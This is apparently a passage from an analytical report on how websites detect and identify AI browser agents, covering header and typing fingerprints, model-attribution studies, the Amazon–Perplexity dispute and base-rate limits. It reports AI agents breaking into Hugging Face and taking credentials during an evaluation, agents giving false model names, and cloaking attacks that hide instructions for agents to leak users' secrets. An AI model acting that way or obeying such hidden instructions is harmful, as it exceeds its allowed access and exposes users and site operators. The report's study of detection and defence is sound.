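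MARK flags page navigations without `Sec-Fetch-User: ?1`, which conflicts with W3C's *Fetch Metadata Request Headers* (2025). Under W3C's rules, browsers send the header only when a user's action triggered the navigation, and MDN's *Sec-Fetch-User* describes the same behavior. If a shop's script moves a customer to a payment page after a few seconds, the browser can correctly omit the header, and MARK would flag the customer.

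Still, in June the test flagged every Browser Use request and 41% of Operator's, but none from the other four agents. Browser Use may open pages with a command that Chromium doesn't count as a user's action. If so, the missing header would be a useful sign of the framework, though not proof of a bot. But MARK's test combines several rules, and the published percentages don't show which one the requests broke.

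Kang and colleagues also treat `Sec-Fetch-Site: none` as a sign of automation. Claude, Gemini and Browser Use always sent this value, but browsers also send it when a person types in an address. The agents probably sent it because the researchers' prompt told every agent to navigate directly to each address. Agents that followed links would send a different value.

### Did the agents rearrange their headers?

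The nearly unique header orders that Kang and colleagues attributed to the agents could instead come from the Go programming language. Go's standard web server stores ordinary headers in a map, a data structure that doesn't keep their order, and Go deliberately varies the order in which a program loops through a map. A logger that looped through this map would record a new order for almost every request, including one from a person using Chrome.

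The study's data support this explanation. MARK took the pseudo-headers from the start of the HTTP/2 connection, before Go could put them in a map, and their usual order was the same for all six agents. It would be strange for six products to constantly shuffle their ordinary headers while keeping the pseudo-headers in a consistent order.

This is still an inference, because a Go program can recover the original order if its developer reads the raw connection data. Checking the logger's published code could settle the question, as could sending the same request 100 times with curl. If the log shows many orders for those requests, the agents aren't responsible.

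### How long the signals last

Some of ChatGPT agent's signals have changed faster than others. Its user-agent string listed Chrome 138 in Willison's 2025 log and Chrome 141 in early 2026, but it signed its requests both times. The t13d2812h2 handshake appeared in January and February 2026 and again in the data Kang and colleagues began collecting in April. Several other tools changed noticeably during the four months that Fayolle and colleagues ran their sites.

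| Signal | What it identifies | How easily an update would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the IP address | Host, or a proxy in front of it | Very easily: the operator can choose another route |
| Cipher order | Host's processor | Rarely through software, but a move to other hardware can change it |
| Core count and screen size | Host's configuration | Easily: the provider can edit its machine image |
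| JA4 code | Browser's network code, or a relay's | Some browser updates change it |
| Kyber768 or ML-KEM | Approximate age of the browser | Any update from an old build to a current one |
| HeadlessChrome in client hints | Browser's launch mode | Very easily: it depends on one setting |
| Missing Sec-Fetch-User | Possibly the framework's way of opening pages | Easily, in a new framework release |
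| Permission value "default" | Product: Crawl4AI's stealth mode | Very easily: its developers can fix the bug |
| Mouse and typing patterns | Product's harness, perhaps also its model | Fairly easily, through a new model or harness |
| Valid signature | Product, at the level its operator declares | Browser updates don't affect it, but the operator can stop signing |

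## What can be detected when the agent runs in the user's own browser?

Local agents, such as Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's browser Comet, are the hardest to recognise because their IP address, handshake and device attributes are the user's own. If the agent shares the browser's cookies and saved passwords, it also acts through the user's accounts. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, a blog post by a former Mozilla employee, concludes that such an agent is "basically the user".

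The person and the agent can also take turns. A shopper might type a password, ask the agent to fill the basket, and then pay by hand. All three steps have the same cookies and device attributes, so a detector that gives the whole session one label will get part of it wrong. A site operator who mainly wants to protect payments would do better to judge the payment step separately.

### Traces of the agent's own code

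A website can easily detect some extensions, such as the helper extension in Manus's browser, by requesting one of their files. Chrome allows this only for files that the extension's developer has made accessible to web pages, so the developer can block this test. The test also can't show whether the agent or the person is acting, because the browser returns the file even when the person is browsing by hand.

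Changes to the page are better evidence that an agent is active. An agent may add a status bar or label the buttons before it takes a screenshot, and a script can detect these new elements. Ad blockers and translation tools change pages too, so a site has to look for elements specific to one product, such as Genspark's floating bar.

A site can also check the `isTrusted` property of clicks and keystrokes, which is false if a script created the event, including a script from an extension. But the property is true if a program sends the input through the Chrome DevTools Protocol, which extensions can request permission to use. Password managers may also create untrusted events when they fill in a form. A site therefore learns more from the order and timing of events than from this property alone.

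### Seven agents and 56 students

*FP-Agent*, released in May 2026, is the most detailed test of this kind of evidence. Wang and colleagues ran Atlas, Claude for Chrome, Comet, Browser Use and Skyvern on their own computers, and ChatGPT agent and Manus in the cloud. Each agent made 1,000 visits, divided among three tasks:

- booking a flight through a form with text fields, a date picker and drop-down menus
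- searching a shop for keyboards under $50 and adding three to the basket
- reading a forum thread and posting a summary as a reply.

The local agents ran on a MacBook, a Windows laptop and a Linux desktop, depending on which systems they supported. For comparison, 56 undergraduates did each task three times on their own computers. The study reports 546 human visits, slightly more than the 504 this design should produce. Each agent and student had a separate copy of the site at a random address.

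They trained classifiers on 80% of the visits and tested them on the rest.

| Evidence | F1, agents only | F1, agents and people |
|---|---|---|
| Browser attributes | 0.797 | 0.822 |
| Behaviour | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Both | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The browser score rose when the researchers added people to the seven agents, but the people alone could account for the increase. If the classifier recognised every person and did no better on the agents, the new average would be (7 × 0.797 + 1) / 8, or 0.822, which is the reported score. People were probably easy to recognise because they used computers that no agent used. An agent running on a student's laptop would have had much the same browser attributes as the student, so the higher score doesn't show that these attributes can reveal a local agent.

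### Why Atlas, Browser Use and Claude shared a fingerprint

On the MacBook, these three agents had identical browser fingerprints. Each used a Chromium-based browser that reported the machine's real values, such as its 1440 × 900 screen and eight processor cores.

When several agents share a fingerprint, the classifier picks the one that had it most often in training. All of Atlas's visits came from the MacBook, but only some of Browser Use's and Claude's did, so the classifier labelled all three as Atlas. A site that blocked Atlas on this evidence would also block the other two.

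Comet and Skyvern had their own fingerprints on the same machines. On Windows, Comet reported the font Gill Sans, which Claude and Browser Use reported only on macOS. On the MacBook, Skyvern replaced the real screen size, time zone and plugins with a 1920 × 1080 screen, New York time and no plugins, and it reported the same values on Linux.

### How agents type, click and scroll

The clearest behavioural differences were in typing. The gap in this table is the average time between releasing one key and pressing the next.

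| Visitor | Usual way of entering text | Gap | Key held down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas | Triggers a paste event by program | None | None |
| Comet | The same, after Ctrl+A on Windows | None | 3.0 ms |
| ChatGPT agent | Pastes with Ctrl+V | None | 66.6 ms |
| Claude for Chrome | Sets the field's value by program | 0.6 ms, if told to type | 0.9 ms |
| Browser Use | Keystrokes | 5.3 ms | 10.2 ms |
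| Skyvern | Keystrokes for up to 20 characters | 9.5 ms | 11.3 ms |
| Manus | Keystrokes | 1.4 ms | 52.9 ms |
| Students | Keystrokes | 120.4 ms | 97.5 ms |

At their typing speeds, a student takes about 2.7 seconds to type "San Francisco", Skyvern takes 0.26 seconds and Browser Use takes 0.20 seconds. The students' rhythm also varied far more, and they often pressed the next key before releasing the last one. A developer could slow an agent down by changing one number, but imitating the irregular rhythm and overlapping key presses would take more work.

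On some visits, ChatGPT agent pasted with Ctrl+V even though its browser attributes indicated a Mac, where the shortcut is Cmd+V.

Every agent produced a single pointer movement event at the target and then clicked immediately, while students produced a stream of movement events along a curved path. The range of curvature was the second most useful feature in the combined classifier, after the presence of a paste event. Kang and colleagues found that Skyvern moved the mouse further than other agents, which is compatible with single movement events if they counted the distance between jumps.

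Scrolling depended on how the agent read the page. Skyvern and Manus usually jumped straight to an element, as a program can when it knows from the page's structure where everything is. Atlas, Claude, Comet and ChatGPT agent scrolled in several bursts, which would suit an agent that examines a screenshot after each move. Browser Use did both. Students generally scrolled further and for longer than the agents, but ChatGPT agent exceeded them on both measures, so a long scroll isn't evidence of a person.

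### From source code to keystrokes

Skyvern and Browser Use are open source, so Wang and colleagues could compare their measurements with the code.

If a text has more than 20 characters, Skyvern's code inserts all but the last 20 programmatically and types the rest with 10-millisecond gaps. A 300-character forum reply produces one insertion of 280 characters and then 20 keystrokes. "San Francisco" has only 13 characters, so Skyvern types all of it. The measured gap of 9.5 milliseconds closely matches the code. A site could look for long texts in which only the last 20 characters were typed. This is a much more specific sign than fast typing, but it works only until Skyvern's developers change the number.

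Skyvern's scrolling comes from Playwright, which by default can bring an element into view instantly, so a sudden jump is better evidence of Playwright than of Skyvern. Skyvern also repeatedly typed an answer, deleted it and typed another with the same meaning. Wang and colleagues suggest that it was trying out different answers from its language model, so this behavior may depend partly on the model.

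Browser Use's typing matched its code less closely. The code holds each key for 1 millisecond and waits 18 before the next, but the page recorded holds of 10.2 milliseconds and gaps of 5.3. Wang and colleagues think that the browser handled the events late and in batches, and spent time drawing the text while each key was down. That would lengthen the holds and shorten the gaps, but it doesn't fully explain why a hold and gap together took 15.5 milliseconds instead of the 19 in the code. Delays should average out over a long text, so the difference may come from short fields or a different typing routine.

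A site therefore can't just copy timing thresholds from an agent's source code, and a slower computer might change the timings again. Counting events may be more reliable. Browser Use clears each field before typing, which triggers an extra "change" event, the signal that a field has a new value. On the flight form, it produced about twice as many change events as the other agents, and that number shouldn't depend much on the computer's speed.

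### Unfamiliar tasks and early verdicts

The classifier got its near-perfect behavioural score on tasks it had been trained on. Wang and colleagues then trained it on two tasks and tested it on the third.

| Task left out of training | F1, behaviour | F1, behaviour and browser |
|---|---|---|
| Forum | 0.800 | 0.932 |
| Flight booking | 0.630 | 0.968 |
| Shopping | 0.743 | 0.971 |

An agent's behaviour changes with the task, because each page calls for different actions, and it can also change with the user's instructions. In the forum task, agents were prompted to type instead of pasting, and only Claude switched to keystrokes. A classifier trained on the other two tasks had no examples of Claude typing to learn from.

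The combined scores held up better, but the same agents used the same computers for all three tasks. The browser attributes could therefore have helped identify an agent by the researchers' equipment, which wouldn't work for a local agent on a customer's computer. The behaviour column is a better guide for local agents, though it may understate how well behaviour separates agents from people, because the average also counts cases where one agent was mistaken for another.

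A site also needs time to collect this evidence. Wang and colleagues measured accuracy after periods from 5 to 180 seconds, starting with the visitor's first recorded action. The combined classifier stopped improving after about one minute, and the classifier using behaviour alone stopped after about three. Most agents finished their tasks within three minutes, so a site relying on behaviour might not reach its most accurate result until the agent had finished. A shop would have to act on weaker evidence or ask for confirmation before payment.

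### Comparison with Cloudflare

Wang and colleagues turned on both AI-blocking controls in Cloudflare's free plan and sent the agents to the site again. Cloudflare fully blocked only Manus; the other six agents completed all three tasks. Cloudflare did stop requests from ClaudeBot and Perplexity-User, but these came from Anthropic's and Perplexity's servers, while Claude and Comet kept working in the local browser. Manus is in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots, so Cloudflare probably recognised it by its declared identity.

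*FP-Agent* recognised all seven, but the comparison is uneven. Its classifier was trained on these agents, while Cloudflare's free controls mainly target crawlers and assistants that identify themselves. Cloudflare could have recognised ChatGPT agent by its signature, so it probably got through because the blocking rules didn't cover it. The test shows that the free controls don't stop local agents, but not how well Cloudflare's paid detection would do.

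### Amazon's dispute over Comet

Amazon has spent more than a year trying to keep the Assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser out of its store. The Assistant is an optional local agent that can shop in the user's Amazon account. *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a letter from Amazon's lawyer to Perplexity, says Amazon noticed the Assistant's activity in early August 2025 even though Comet identified itself as Google Chrome. The letter doesn't say how Amazon recognised it.

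Amazon introduced a technical barrier on 19 August. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports that Amazon's complaint alleges Perplexity released a new version of Comet that got past the barrier within 24 hours. If so, Amazon could detect a local agent, but a single update defeated the block.

Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would let Amazon identify and block the Assistant, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Educated Guesswork points out that new browsers often copy Chrome's string so that sites work properly. This is a good reason for Comet to look like Chrome while a person is browsing, but a weaker reason to hide the Assistant, because Comet could send a separate header only while the Assistant is acting. Naming Comet in the string wouldn't let Amazon distinguish the Assistant from human shoppers, since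 people also use Comet to shop by hand.

Amazon argues that it needs to know when an agent is acting to manage security risks. Hidden instructions on a web page can hijack an agent, and Brave has demonstrated such an attack on Comet that exposed a user's email. Amazon also says that the Assistant may miss the best price or delivery option. According to Digital Commerce 360 (2025), Perplexity replies that login details stay on the user's device and that Amazon mainly wants to show people advertising. Both sides have a point, because the attacks are real and an agent that ignores sponsored products threatens Amazon's income.

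Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026, a district judge ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of Amazon accounts while the case continued. eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access* reports that she found strong evidence that the Assistant entered accounts with the users' permission but without Amazon's. The federal law requires a loss of at least $5,000, and Amazon met this requirement partly by counting the staff time it spent building tools to detect and block Comet. An appeals court paused the order about a week later.

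On 4 August 2026, the appeals court cancelled the order. According to *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026), the court concluded that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers. The browser on the user's computer requests Amazon's pages, and the Assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions in return. This reasoning might not protect a cloud agent, because the provider's own machines contact the site.

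McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, notes that the ruling leaves open whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws. It also lets Amazon regulate its users through its terms of service. To enforce a ban on agents through those terms, Amazon would still have to recognise an agent that looks like a customer's Chrome.

Amazon asked for a rehearing, but the appeals court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law instead of hacking law (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). In it, Amazon also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. This could matter because the August ruling depended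 on the court's understanding of how Comet works. The case is now back in the district court, and the March order no longer keeps the Assistant out of Amazon's store.

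## Can a fingerprint name the model or the operator behind an agent?

Amazon could sue Perplexity because it knew Perplexity had made the agent shopping in its store. When an agent doesn't identify itself, the site's owner usually doesn't know which company is behind it or which language model controls its actions.

Browser and machine attributes can't identify an agent's model, because they stay the same if the operator switches models. A harness such as Browser Use can call many models, and many harnesses can call the same one, as they did with GPT-5-mini in Kang and colleagues' tests.

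Evidence about the model has to come from its behavior, such as where it clicks, how long it takes to act and what it writes.

### Fourteen models on two websites

*Known By Their Actions* (Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a site that already knows its visitor is an agent can identify the model from clicks and pauses alone. All 14 models used the same browser and the same harness, Midscene.js, which showed them only screenshots.

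Each model attempted 1,050 tasks, which were questions to answer from Wikipedia (from the 2WikiMultiHop and FRAMES sets) and products to find on Amazon (from WebShop and DeepShop). A script recorded clicks, key presses, scrolls and page changes, and the researchers reduced each visit to 41 numbers. These included the time before the first action, the variation in the gaps between actions, the share of clicks in the top quarter of the window, and how far the agent had scrolled before leaving a page. They trained a classifier made of decision trees on half the tasks and tested it on a quarter.

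| Task set | Average F1, 14 models | Easiest model to identify | Hardest model to identify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultiHop | 0.79 | Seed-2.0-Lite, 0.96 | Qwen3.5-9B, 0.64 |
| FRAMES | 0.75 | Qwen3.5-27B, 0.97 | Gemini 3 Flash, 0.53 |
| WebShop | 0.74 | Seed-2.0-Lite, 0.93 | GLM-4.6V-Flash, 0.45 |
| DeepShop | 0.73 | Qwen3.5-27B, 0.88 | Gemma-4-26B, 0.58 |

The study's headline figure of 96% is the score for one model on one task set. The averages of 73% to 79% better indicate how well the method works, and they are still far above the roughly 7% expected from guessing.

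More capable models were not noticeably easier or harder to identify. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 88% of the FRAMES test questions correctly, and the classifier identified it with an F1 of 0.69. UI-TARS-1.5-7B answered under 3% correctly and was identified with an F1 of 0.90. Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that ability and identifiability are largely unrelated, but 14 models are too few to rule out a moderate link. UI-TARS finished only 10 of the 75 questions within the 40-turn limit, so the classifier may partly have recognised its behaviour when stuck.

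### The model or its server?

Timing contributed most to the result, especially the variation in the gaps between actions. This is a problem for model attribution because a slow server lengthens the gaps whichever model it runs. The researchers ran nine models on their own graphics processors and reached the other five through online services, so part of each fingerprint may come from the hosting rather than the model.

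To check this, they ran three models under two different serving programs. A classifier trained on one program had an F1 of 0.83 to 0.84 on the other. Without timing data, it still scored 0.70 to 0.73, compared with about 0.33 for guessing, so the actions themselves contain information about the model. But the researchers didn't vary the type of processor or the server's location, both of which can differ between two customers using the same model.

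One result suggests that the recordings contained accidental clues. The classifier identified Qwen3.5-27B on FRAMES with an F1 of 0.97 when trained on FRAMES, but only 0.02 when trained on 2WikiMultiHop, which also consists of Wikipedia questions. A stable habit of the model should have carried over between such similar tasks. A change in server speed between the two sets of recordings could explain the drop, but the published results don't establish the cause.

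### Short visits, new harnesses and unknown models

The classifier needed a fairly long visit. Its F1, averaged over the four task sets, was 0.27 after 10 events, 0.56 after 50 and 0.72 after 100, close to the 0.75 it reached on complete visits. Each key press counts as an event, so an agent that types a search term might produce its first ten events before opening any results.

Changing the harness lowered the classifiers' scores much more. Lugoloobi and colleagues ran six of the models again with Browser Use, which supplies page text as well as screenshots. Classifiers trained and tested on the same harness had an F1 of 0.80 to 0.83. Training on one harness and testing on the other lowered F1 to between 0.10 and 0.21, while guessing among six models gives about 0.17. Training on visits from both harnesses raised it to between 0.74 and 0.81.

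Pooling the visits helps because the classifier then has examples of every model on both harnesses. It doesn't produce a fingerprint that identifies a model on a harness the site has never recorded. To cover 14 models on ten harnesses, a site would need examples of 140 combinations and would have to replace some of those examples after updates.

The fingerprints also depended on the website. A classifier trained on Wikipedia visits scored 0.30 on Amazon, and one trained on Amazon scored 0.26 on Wikipedia.

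A real site will also get visits from models its classifier wasn't trained on. To simulate this, the researchers left out one model at a time and measured how well the classifier separated its visits from those of known models. They used AUROC, the probability that a random visit from the unknown model looks less familiar to the classifier than a random visit from a known one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Most models scored above 0.60, and GPT-5.4 scored highest, at 0.84. Seed-2.0-Lite, the easiest model to identify in two of the four closed-world tests, scored below 0.5 on three task sets, which means its visits looked more familiar than those of known models more often than not.

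### Disguising a model's behaviour

An agent's developer can add random delays between actions. These delays sharply reduced the accuracy of a classifier trained on ordinary visits, but retraining on delayed visits restored most of it. The retrained classifier relied more on the spread of click positions and on how often the agent pressed keys such as Enter and Tab.

Giving every model the same browsing instructions had a similar effect. In a test with four models, the classifier's F1 score fell from 0.92 to 0.44, then rose to 0.96 after it was retrained on visits that followed the instructions.

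Retraining took about three seconds, but a site must first collect suitable visits from known models. Gathering the original data took about three days and cost $2,890 in model fees. A developer who often changed the delays and instructions could therefore make identification more expensive, though this would slow the agent.

### Why answers identify a model better than clicks

A site can learn more about the model behind an agent by asking it questions. *CAPTA* (Yan, Huang and Duan, 2026) replaces the usual CAPTCHA puzzle with multiple-choice questions that have no right answer. When asked 20 times to choose a colour of the rainbow, DeepSeek-V4-Flash always chose red and Claude Sonnet 5 always chose blue.

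CAPTA compares an agent's answers with 50 earlier answers from each model. Suppose a question offers seven colours and one model chose blue all 50 times. CAPTA adds one to every count so that no colour has a probability of zero. Blue then has a probability of 51/57, or 0.89, and each other colour has 1/57, or 0.02. If the agent answers blue, this model is 51 times as likely to have given that answer as one that always chose red. CAPTA multiplies each model's probabilities across all the questions and picks the model with the highest result.

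With ten questions, CAPTA identified the right model 99.0% of the time among 25 models. Yan and colleagues also tested seven models on four harnesses, using the same reference answers for all of them. Accuracy was 94.1% after ten answers and 99.7% after 30. After ten answers, accuracy was lowest for Claude Sonnet 5 on OpenClaw, at 67.1%, perhaps because OpenClaw warns the model not to trust outside content. CAPTA also handled unfamiliar models better than the click classifier did. With 20 known models and five unknown ones, it rejected 89.9% of the unknown ones and identified 94.7% of the known ones.

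These agents reached the test through an add-on for a weather service that told them to expect verification. An agent browsing an ordinary page might refuse the questions or ask its user first.

The text an agent writes can also identify its model. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) built decoy servers for agents that attack computer systems. One decoy offers fake access keys, but only after the agent states which model it uses and writes several short work records. They compared the short letter sequences in this text with samples from 15 models. The text alone identified the right model in about half the runs, while the model names the agents declared were right in 88% to 90%.

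| Evidence | Familiar harness | Unfamiliar harness |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks and timing, 6 models (Lugoloobi and colleagues) | F1 of 0.80–0.83 | F1 of 0.10–0.21 |
| Written text, 15 models (Pasquini and colleagues) | 45% and 54% correct on two decoys | 41% and 51% correct |
| Ten multiple-choice answers (Yan and colleagues) | 99.0% correct, 25 models queried directly | 94.1% correct, 7 models on four harnesses |

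The model produces its words and choices directly, while the harness shapes every click and pause. This is probably why text and answers identify a model much more reliably than clicks and pauses do when the harness changes. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) identified 24 models with 91% to 99% accuracy by observing how coding agents solve set tasks, but it used separate reference data for each harness.

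Pasquini and colleagues also identified the harness. One decoy displays three fake credentials in different formats. Some harnesses hide parts of such secrets before the model reads them, so the form in which a credential is returned reveals the harness. The decoy also leaves a request unanswered for 150 seconds, because harnesses time out after different intervals. These and similar checks identified the harness correctly in 92% of runs, though the test covered only four harnesses.

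### When an agent gives the wrong name

A model's answer about its own identity is not reliable evidence. When Yan and colleagues asked 25 models to identify themselves, only 20 of the 250 answers were exactly right, and all ten answers from DeepSeek-V4-Flash named gpt-4o-mini.

The agents in Pasquini and colleagues' study did much better, probably because many of them could read the model's name in their harness's settings. Some gave it in the format that a model-routing service uses. The decoys also rejected common false names until the agent tried another. Nobody had told the agents to lie, but 32% of runs still included at least one false name. On one decoy, 13 of the 15 models gave the name of an old Claude model at some point. An investigator who found that name in a log could easily blame the wrong company.

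Deliberate lies were more effective. Six models were told to give a particular false name, and they did so in 92% of runs. Identification by declared name fell from 95% to 8% accuracy, while identification by writing style fell only from 81% to 77%. The writing test was fairly easy because the classifier already had samples from the same models, harnesses and task. An attacker could also have a second model rewrite the text, which this experiment didn't test.

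### What a shared fingerprint says about the operator

If two shops compare their logs and find agents with the same handshake, browser attributes and typing pattern, the same software probably made both visits. If the core count, fonts and graphics name also match an unusual server setup, the visits may have come from the same provider's machines.

The shops can't conclude that one company ran both agents. Wang and colleagues found that Atlas, Browser Use and Claude for Chrome, which have different makers, reported the same screen size on both Windows and Mac. Anyone can also download an open-source harness and run it on a rented server. Even if both visits came from one commercial service, two customers may have sent them, one to compare prices and the other to test stolen passwords.

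An attacker can mislead investigators by renting a server from the same cloud company as a well-known agent, copying its browser attributes and using its name. The attackers on the online marketplace used a consumer agent's name in this way. The simplest method is to open an account and use the real product. Every technical trace would then be genuine, and only the provider's records could show which customer gave the instructions.

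Other evidence can narrow the gap between software and operator:

| Evidence | What it can establish | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| IP address ownership | The network or hosting company | The operator may rent the server or route traffic through someone's home connection |
| Account on the site | The customer whose account the agent used | Someone may have stolen the account or opened it under a false name |
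| Valid signature | The service that holds the key | It doesn't identify the user, and a thief can use a stolen key |
| Provider's logs | The session, the model and the customer's account | The provider may have deleted the logs or refuse to share them |

These sources are most convincing when they agree and no single party could easily have forged them all. An attacker can choose an IP address and a browser name in minutes, but can't normally change another company's logs.

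Attackers' mistakes sometimes help investigators identify an agent. Pasquini and colleagues describe a campaign in which the security company Palo Alto Networks identified the model (DeepSeek) and the harness (Hermes Agent) from files the attacker had accidentally exposed.

### How investigators linked the Hugging Face break-in to OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an analysis of more than 17,000 recorded events, including the commands the agents had run. A website gets far less evidence from an ordinary visit. Hugging Face could say that the harness looked like one for security research, but it didn't know which model the agents used, and it named no operator.

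According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company's monitoring detected unusual activity by its own agents on 19 July, which at first seemed unrelated to the break-in. The next day, staff found Hugging Face credentials in files from an outside storage account that the agents had used. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face's own investigation had found the same storage account and the hostname of an OpenAI server that stored software packages.

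None of these links came from a browser or model fingerprint. The matching credentials alone might have left some doubt, because the agents had put some stolen data in public places where others could have copied it. The storage account and hostname made another explanation much less likely. OpenAI then identified the models involved, mainly an internal research model but also GPT-5.6 Sol. It also knew the agents had been taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation, which nobody could have established from Hugging Face's logs alone.

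### What a hostile site can do with a correct identification

A site that recognises agents can show them different content from what people see, a practice known as cloaking. Zychlinski (2025), in *A Whole New World*, warns that a site could hide malicious instructions in the agents' version. A user who checks the page would not see them, and neither would a security scanner that looks like an ordinary browser.

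Zychlinski tested the idea on an internal website with Cursor, a coding assistant, running three models. The site showed people ordinary documentation but showed the agent a version with a request for a secret stored on the user's computer. The attack worked with all three models. This small test of one product with models from 2025 shows that the attack is possible, but it is weak evidence of how often it would work on current agents.

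The site needed only to know that its visitor was an agent. If it also knew the model, it could choose instructions that had worked on that model before. Lugoloobi and colleagues add that it could serve pages designed to make an expensive model reason at length, which would raise the user's bill. They measured identification but didn't carry out these attacks. Their results suggest a practical obstacle, since an agent may read a harmful page long before it has produced the 50 or 100 events needed to identify its model. Multiple-choice questions could identify the model faster if the agent answered them.

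Zychlinski suggests that agents randomise their browser attributes to blend in with people. But random values can create combinations that no genuine browser has, and an agent that hides from hostile sites also hides from honest ones. Signing every request has the opposite drawback, because it identifies the agent to hostile sites too. Zychlinski's other proposals avoid this conflict. An agent can keep the model that reads web pages separate from the one with access to private data, and security scanners can imitate agents to check whether a site shows agents a different page.

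## How reliable would these methods be on live traffic?

In most of the tests described so far, the classifier had trained on every kind of visitor it later had to recognise, and the researchers knew who had made each visit. A live site has neither advantage, so near-perfect scores from these closed-world tests are a poor guide to how many agents the site would catch or how many customers it would wrongly flag.

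### When a classifier learns the test machine

A classifier uses any difference that separates the groups in its training data. If all the people in a study use one computer and all the agents use others, the classifier can get a perfect score by recognising the computer.

This could have happened in Kang and colleagues' study, where all 30 participants used one researcher's laptop so that the server wouldn't log their own network addresses. The researchers tested the classifier again after removing features that might depend on the device, browser or network path, including JA4 codes and client hints. The F1 score for recognising people from TLS and HTTP/2 evidence fell from 0.966 to 0.836, so the classifier had partly relied on the laptop or its software. The combined score stayed at 1.000, but they had kept all the behavioural features. Those can also depend on the laptop, because its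 screen affects where people click and its trackpad affects how the pointer moves.

Fayolle and colleagues avoided part of this problem by using the same two Linux computers for people and local tools, so the processor and fonts couldn't distinguish the two, but the screen settings still could. Wang and colleagues had the widest range of machines used by people, with 57 browser fingerprints from 56 students at one university. But no student used a computer that also ran an agent, and the students visited a separate version of the site with some identifying scripts turned off. Either difference could have helped the classifier pick out people without learning anything about agents.

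These choices also explain why browser attributes scored lower in *FP-Agent* (0.82) than in Fayolle and colleagues' study (0.93). In *FP-Agent*, three agents had the same fingerprint because they ran on the same MacBook, while nearly every tool in the other study had its own browser build, settings or cloud machine. If each agent in *FP-Agent* had run on its own laptop, the score might have risen to nearly 1 without any agent becoming easier to recognise in practice.

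*Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* (Nilforushan, Sugiura and colleagues, 2026) tested the problem directly on *FP-Agent*'s public data. It left out behaviour and measured how well a simple classifier separated agents from people. The AUROC (0.5 is no better than guessing) was 0.980 when no browser set-up appeared in both the training and test data. It fell to 0.618 when no device appeared in both. The agents' visits came from only seven devices, so 0.618 is imprecise, but such a large drop is strong evidence that the classifier had mostly learned to recognise particular devices.

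Checks for contradictory attributes held up better, at 0.774, probably because of the cloud agents. Fixed consistency rules flagged 1,954 of the 1,983 visits from ChatGPT agent and Manus and none of the 546 human visits. They flagged only one of the 5,190 visits from the five local agents.

Behavioural tests can have a similar flaw. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* reports F1 scores of about 0.99. But its agent data came from Claude doing ten web tasks and its human data from a public collection of people solving CAPTCHAs, so part of the difference in behaviour may come from the tasks.

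### How much a test without errors can prove

A classifier that makes no errors on a small group of people may still make many on a large one. If its true false positive rate is p, the chance of n independent human visits without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result:

`p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)`, or roughly 3/n

The approximation is known as the rule of three.

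| Study | Human visits tested | Highest plausible false positive rate | Why it could be higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | 30 | 10% | One laptop |
| Wang and colleagues | About 109 | 2.8% | Several visits per student |
| Fayolle and colleagues | About 8 per round | 31% | Two computers, used only by the researchers |

The 109 visits are a fifth of the 546 that students made. They aren't independent, because a classifier that recognises one visit by a student will probably recognise that student's other visits. If each student's visits all got the same result, the sample would effectively be at most 56 people, and the limit would rise to 5.4%. Wang and colleagues also describe splitting the data by visit, not by person, so most students probably had visits in both the training and test data. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the classifier would perform on people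 who weren't in the training data.

For traits of the machine, such as the handshake, Kang and colleagues' 30 sessions are closer to a sample of one.

### When agents are rare

If a detector catches 95% of agents and wrongly flags 1% of people, the share of its flags that are correct depends heavily on how common agents are in the traffic.

| Visits from agents | Agents caught | People flagged | Flags that are right |
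|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 190,000 | 98,000 | 66% |
| 0.2% | 19,000 | 99,800 | 16% |

The number of people flagged hardly changes, because nearly all visitors are people in both cases.

The best available figures on how common agents are come from vendors. AI agents made 1.25% of requests to DataDome's customers in the year to June 2026, according to *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds* (Rijo, 2026). That figure includes crawlers that only fetch text. Agents that operate a browser are much rarer. DataDome counted 58.2 million requests from them in September 2026, according to *AI agent traffic surges as security systems struggle to detect impostors* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). If total traffic was close to the previous year's average of about 350 billion requests a month, these agents made about one request in 6,000. At that share, fewer than 2% of the example detector's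 flags would be correct.

This is only a rough guide, because requests aren't the same as visits. DataDome also counts only the agents it recognises, so its total may leave out a local agent that looks like ordinary Chrome.

### Adding a second signal

A site can reduce false alarms by flagging a visitor only if two signals both indicate an agent. Suppose a second signal has the same error rates as the first, and 0.2% of the 10 million visits come from agents.

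| Rule for flagging | Agents caught | People flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signal | 19,000 | 99,800 | 16% |
| Either of two independent signals | 19,950 | 198,602 | 9% |
| Both of two independent signals | 18,050 | 998 | 95% |
| Both signals, with shared false alarms | 18,050 | 29,940 | 38% |

The benefit of a second signal depends heavily on whether its mistakes are independent of the first signal's. If the second signal wrongly flags 1% of people at random, it will repeat only 1% of the first signal's mistakes. In the last row, it repeats 30% of them, and most flags are wrong again.

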